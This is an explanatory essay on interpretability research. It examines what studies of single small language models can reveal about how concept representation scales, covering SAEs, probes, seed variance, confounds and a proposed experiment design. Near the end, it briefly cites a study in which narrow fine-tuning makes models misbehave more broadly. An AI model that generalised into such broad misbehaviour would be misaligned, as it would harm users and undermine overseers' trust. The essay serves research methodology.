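A study of one model can show that a property exists in models of that size. If a researcher finds a neuron in Qwen2.5-0.5B that fires only on French text, then models that small can have such neurons, whether or not larger ones do. One example can also disprove a universal claim. Guide Labs trained models whose concepts became more disentangled with size, so larger models are not always harder to interpret, though that could still be true of models trained the usual way.

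A study of one model can also test whether a method works beyond the model it was developed on. *TaxoSAE* (2026) proposes an SAE that accounts for how categories nest, as sparrows are birds and birds are animals. The paper works mainly with GPT-2 but repeats one set of experiments on Qwen2.5-0.5B to see whether the method transfers. It first fine-tunes Qwen until the model answers every question about the facts and categories correctly, which confirms that the model has the relevant information. But it uses a single seed and doesn't tune the choice of layer. It also has to try a wider range of intervention strengths, because the best strength differs from GPT-2's. These experiments can show that the method can work on another model, but not how its performance depends on size.

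Studies of one model can also expose problems with a method. The forum post *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* examines the 0.5-billion-parameter chat model from Qwen 1.5, which has a "refusal direction" associated with declining requests. An SAE trained on chat conversations could rebuild this direction from far fewer entries than one trained on the Pile, a general collection of text. Since both SAEs described the same model, the difference came from their training text. A researcher with only the Pile SAE might have concluded that small models represent refusal messily.

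A study of a single model can even show a trend, as long as it isn't a trend across model sizes. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) records all 147,456 neurons of OpenCoder-1.5B, a model for programming, at 59 points during training and compares them with two untrained references, so it can show how neurons change with training while the parameter count stays the same.

### Why one model gives no slope

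Suppose a researcher tests Qwen2.5-0.5B for 100 concepts and finds a clean direction for 80 of them. Whether this supports a claim about size depends on what the same test would find in a larger model:

| Clean directions in the 0.5B model | Clean directions in the 7B model | Which model is cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 60 | The 0.5B model |
| 80 | 80 | Neither |
| 80 | 95 | The 7B model |

The study supplies only the first column, which is the same in every row. The second column could come from a separate study of a larger model, but only if both studies used the same method. The explanation scores for GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, come from methods too different for the scores to be compared.

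Finding very clean neurons in a small model also doesn't show that small models are more interpretable, because large models have them too. Dravid and colleagues used a neuron in Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a collection of functions in several programming languages, with an F1 of 0.98.

They found this neuron while studying how the number of neurons shared between model families changes with size. They ran the same text through two models of similar size and kept the pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons to the power 0.5 to 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about ten times as many shared ones, but the fraction of its neurons that are shared would be about 80% lower.

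As their mathematical model predicts, the shared neurons were more selective in larger models and the rest were less selective. A comparison could therefore favour either size, depending on which neurons a researcher examined. However, the study measured selectivity indirectly, by how narrowly a neuron's output favours particular tokens, so a neuron that makes all French words more likely would look unselective even if it responded only to French.

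### What small-model studies conclude about size

None of these studies of single small models concludes that concepts are cleaner in small models than in large ones, though some other projects make weaker remarks that bear on size. BluelightAI's *Cross layer transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM family* presents features for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, extracted with the same kind of replacement for MLP layers that Anthropic uses in circuit tracing. The company reports "anecdotally" that clear, abstract features were easier to find than in other analyses. It doesn't attribute this to the models' size, which would require measuring a larger model with the same tools.

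The forum post *Making an LLM interpretability playground* does draw a conclusion about size, but in the opposite direction. Its author trained an SAE with about 16,000 features on layer 9 of Gemma 3 270M. Some features were clean, such as one for nutrients and other things people ingest. Others seemed polysemantic, including one that responded to words about deaths and injuries and also to words about jobs. Doubling the number of features helped somewhat. The author also tried layer 14, where features were more abstract but less coherent at medium activations, and concluded that "a 270M model was not enough to properly understand language".

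The evidence doesn't support such a general conclusion. The larger dictionary split some of the polysemantic entries, so the SAE caused at least part of the problem. The entry for deaths and jobs might also represent a single concept, such as reports of how many people an event affected. And the loss of coherence at layer 14 is a difference between two layers of one model, so it doesn't show how small models compare with large ones.

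The author next trained an SAE on the middle layer of Qwen3-1.7B, using the same layer position and kind of training text as before to isolate the effect of changing the model. Keeping these the same was sensible, but the new model came from a different family. Gemma 3 1B would have been a better comparison. The author also realised later that training the SAEs on educational web pages had biased the features towards an academic tone.

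### Differences between models other than size

Models from different families differ in much more than size, as Pythia and Qwen2.5 do in Venkatesh's comparison. Differences in their tokenizers can affect the results. A name might be one token in one model and three in another, so a researcher who compares activations on the name's last token may be comparing the whole name with only its last part. Dravid and colleagues dealt with this by aligning the activations to the same positions in the text.

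Comparing models within one family doesn't remove every difference besides size. Google DeepMind trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to imitate a larger model's predictions, but trained the 27B version on text in the usual way. If the smaller models had cleaner concepts, this distillation could be the reason. The amount of training relative to size can also vary. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) makes no claims about multilingual models at larger scales because the larger models in one multilingual experiment were increasingly undertrained for their size.

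Instruction tuning is hard to avoid in studies of behaviour. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (2025) tests whether irrelevant associations in a prompt influence the output of Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters. It uses only instruction-tuned versions, partly because the smaller base models rarely produced meaningful text. It also compresses the 7B model to 4 bits per weight so that everything can run on a single GPU. Any difference between that model and the smaller ones could therefore come from the compression.

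*Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) gives an example of a confound within one model family. It describes a way to add whole words to a model's vocabulary by examining how the model joins fragments into words internally, so that the same text takes fewer tokens. Across four Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8B to 9B, the reduction in tokens grew with model size, except in the 4B model. The researchers suspect that this model's tendency to generate "thinking" tokens interfered. Someone who tested only the 4B model and the next smaller one could have concluded that the method works less well in larger models.

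### Two runs of the same model

Even models of the same size and design differ because of chance. Before training, a developer picks a random seed, which determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training text. To measure the seed's effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters nine more times each, for a total of ten runs at every size.

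The runs usually reached similar accuracy, but two of the ten 410M runs had sudden spikes in their loss and ended up clearly worse than the others. A researcher who had only one of these two runs might have blamed its poor performance on the model's size.

Runs with similar accuracy also gave different answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

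which is 1 if two runs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. It settled at about 0.5. If two runs spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25% of questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 62.5%.

*PolyPythias* doesn't measure polysemanticity, so it is unclear how much it varies between training runs. Suppose the share of monosemantic neurons has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between runs. The difference between one small model and one large model would then have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, even with perfect measurements. With five runs at each size, the margin would be just under 4 points.

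*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites evidence that SAEs trained on the same layer can find quite different features if they start from different random weights. A study that uses SAEs should therefore repeat the SAE training too.

### Choosing layers, concepts and texts

A researcher with only one model still has to choose where to look in it and what to look for. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024) trains probes on several layers of Qwen-0.5B, an earlier model of the same size:

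| Task | Accuracy at the first layer | Accuracy a quarter of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about cities | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Counterfactual statements | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Film reviews | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Sarcasm | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The film reviews, taken alone, might suggest that the model represents concepts well from the first layer on, while the counterfactual statements suggest the opposite. Low accuracy on the counterfactual statements doesn't show that the model holds the concept in a messy form, because the model may never have learned it or may represent it only in later layers.

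How well a probe seems to work also depends on the measure. For a set of common claims, the probe on the first layer had an accuracy of 0.735 but an F1 of only 0.11. We would expect scores like these from a probe that nearly always gives the more common answer. If this probe does that, we can learn almost nothing about the model from its high accuracy.

An effect can even reverse direction between layers. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* tests whether a change of context moves the activations of concrete words, such as "table", more or less than those of abstract words. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activations of concrete words moved slightly less than those of abstract words a quarter of the way through the model (a correlation of −0.09), but more three-quarters of the way through (0.22).

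Models differ in depth, so matching layers by number doesn't make them comparable. The developer HuggingAnalist published SAEs for two Qwen2.5 models, *sae-qwen2.5-0.5B-res* and *Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct Sparse Autoencoders*. Both sets have 16 entries per dimension and were trained on the same amount and mixture of text, so they are unusually well matched. Both include layer 18, but layer 18 is three-quarters of the way through the 0.5B model and less than two-thirds of the way through the 1.5B model. Layer 21 of the larger model would be a fairer match.

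The choice of text can also make a neuron seem easier to interpret than it is. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) found many neurons that seemed to have clear meanings on one collection of text. Many of these meanings disappeared on another, so the study compared four collections, including online questions, Wikipedia and novels. If a researcher tested a small model on simple stories and a large one on a wide range of web pages, the small model could seem more interpretable because of the difference in text.

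### What carries over to larger models

Some results from small models apply to larger ones. van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for seven properties of text, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic, and tracked the probes' scores throughout training. The curves for different model sizes had almost the same shape, with an average correlation of 0.99.

However, a correlation compares the shapes of curves, not their heights. If a score rises at a steady rate from 0.2 to 0.5 in a small model and from 0.4 to 0.9 in a large one, the correlation is 1. In *PolyPythias*, the larger models reached higher scores. They also represented properties such as sentiment more efficiently, according to a measure that compares how compactly a probe can encode the labels using the trained model and using an untrained one. For parts of speech and grammar, efficiency was similar at all sizes. A small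 Pythia model is therefore a good guide to when a larger one learns these properties, but not always to how well the larger one ends up representing them.

Results from models below a certain size can also fail to transfer to larger ones. The researchers divided each training run into stages based on statistics of the model's weights. Stages defined using the 31M, 70M or 160M models were enough to identify the two bad runs of the 410M model, but those defined using the 14M model were not.

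*Signal in the Noise* reports that interference patterns shared by two small models carry over to larger ones. This is further evidence that some findings about small models also apply to larger models.

Researchers differ in how far they generalise their findings. Gurnee and colleagues expected their basic findings about superposition and monosemantic neurons to hold for GPT-4, because they had seen them in seven models over a hundredfold range of sizes. They acknowledged, though, that the largest was far smaller than the leading models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* is more cautious about its main result, a trade-off between how consistent circuits are across examples of a task and how distinct they are from the circuits for other tasks. It suggests that the trade-off could disappear in models with more capacity.

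A kind of neuron or mechanism found in a small model is more likely to exist in larger models than to be equally common in them. For example, Pythia 70M and Pythia 6.9B both have polysemantic neurons, but this doesn't tell us which model has the higher share of neurons that are polysemantic.

### A test that could answer the question

An adequate test would start with one model family and at least four sizes. If size had no effect, single runs at three sizes would still fall in the predicted order one time in six, compared with one time in 24 for four sizes. Pythia is a good choice because its models share their training text and many intermediate versions are public. The *PolyPythias* runs cover ten random seeds at each of five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters. Training a new 6.9B model would take about 17 times as much computation as training a 410M one, so a realistic study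 could estimate the trend from the smaller models and check whether the existing larger ones continue it.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* shows how a 0.5B model can be useful as part of a range of model sizes. It includes six Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, uses only base models to avoid the effects of instruction tuning, and compares layers at the same relative depth. But it has only one run per size, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the more capable models simply had better training data.

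Researchers should fix the list of models before they see any results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) does this in a study of how narrow fine-tuning can make models misbehave more broadly. It takes the most recent suitable model from each of four families, then adds smaller or older models from two of them to study size. This rule prevents the researchers from picking convenient models, but size is still confounded with generation, because in both of these families the model chosen by the rule is a generation newer than the two added ones. Therefore, only the comparisons between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and between Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B isolate size reasonably well.

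The study should also test the same concepts in every model, including both broad ones, such as capital letters, and narrow ones, such as Python constants. Otherwise feature splitting could determine the result. The main comparison should use concepts that a large probe can detect in every model, so that a small model doesn't score lower because of concepts it never learned. Most of these will be common concepts, so the study also needs a random sample of neurons to capture what the larger models have added.

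Matching capability is harder because larger models in a family usually predict text better. One solution is to compare each small model with a larger one twice, once when both are fully trained and once using an earlier version of the larger model that predicts text only as well as the small one. The models differ in capability in the first comparison and in amount of training in the second, so if the same trend appears in both, neither difference alone can explain it.

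The researchers would also need to decide in advance how many neurons a probe may use, how large the dictionaries should be and which relative depths to test. Picking the best layer of each model would favour deeper models, which have more layers to choose from. They should also repeat every measurement on untrained copies. Dravid and colleagues did this with three seeds and found very few matching neurons and no trend with size, so the growth they saw in trained models wasn't just due to having more neurons to match. Each of their matching runs took 4 to 192 hours on an A100 GPU, depending on model size.

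More than one measure is necessary, and the measures shouldn't share a weakness. Ait Hou and Hwa found that switching from neurons to SAEs didn't solve the problem of ambiguous words. Between 18% and 32% of the active SAE features in each layer of GPT-2 failed to distinguish different meanings of the same word, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly identical results. If neuron scores and SAE scores both got worse as models got larger, the cause could still be this shared weakness. Testing a probe on pairs of sentences that use the same word in different senses would help rule that out.

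Finally, the researchers should say beforehand what result would count against the claim. For example, they could take "neurons become more polysemantic with size" to mean that the share of monosemantic neurons falls by at least 3 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. The measured change, with a 95% margin that reflects the variation between seeds, could then lead to three conclusions:

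| Change per tenfold increase in parameters | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −5 ± 1 points | Supports the claim |
| 0 ± 2 points | Counts against the claim |
| −2 ± 4 points | Undecided; more runs or sizes needed |
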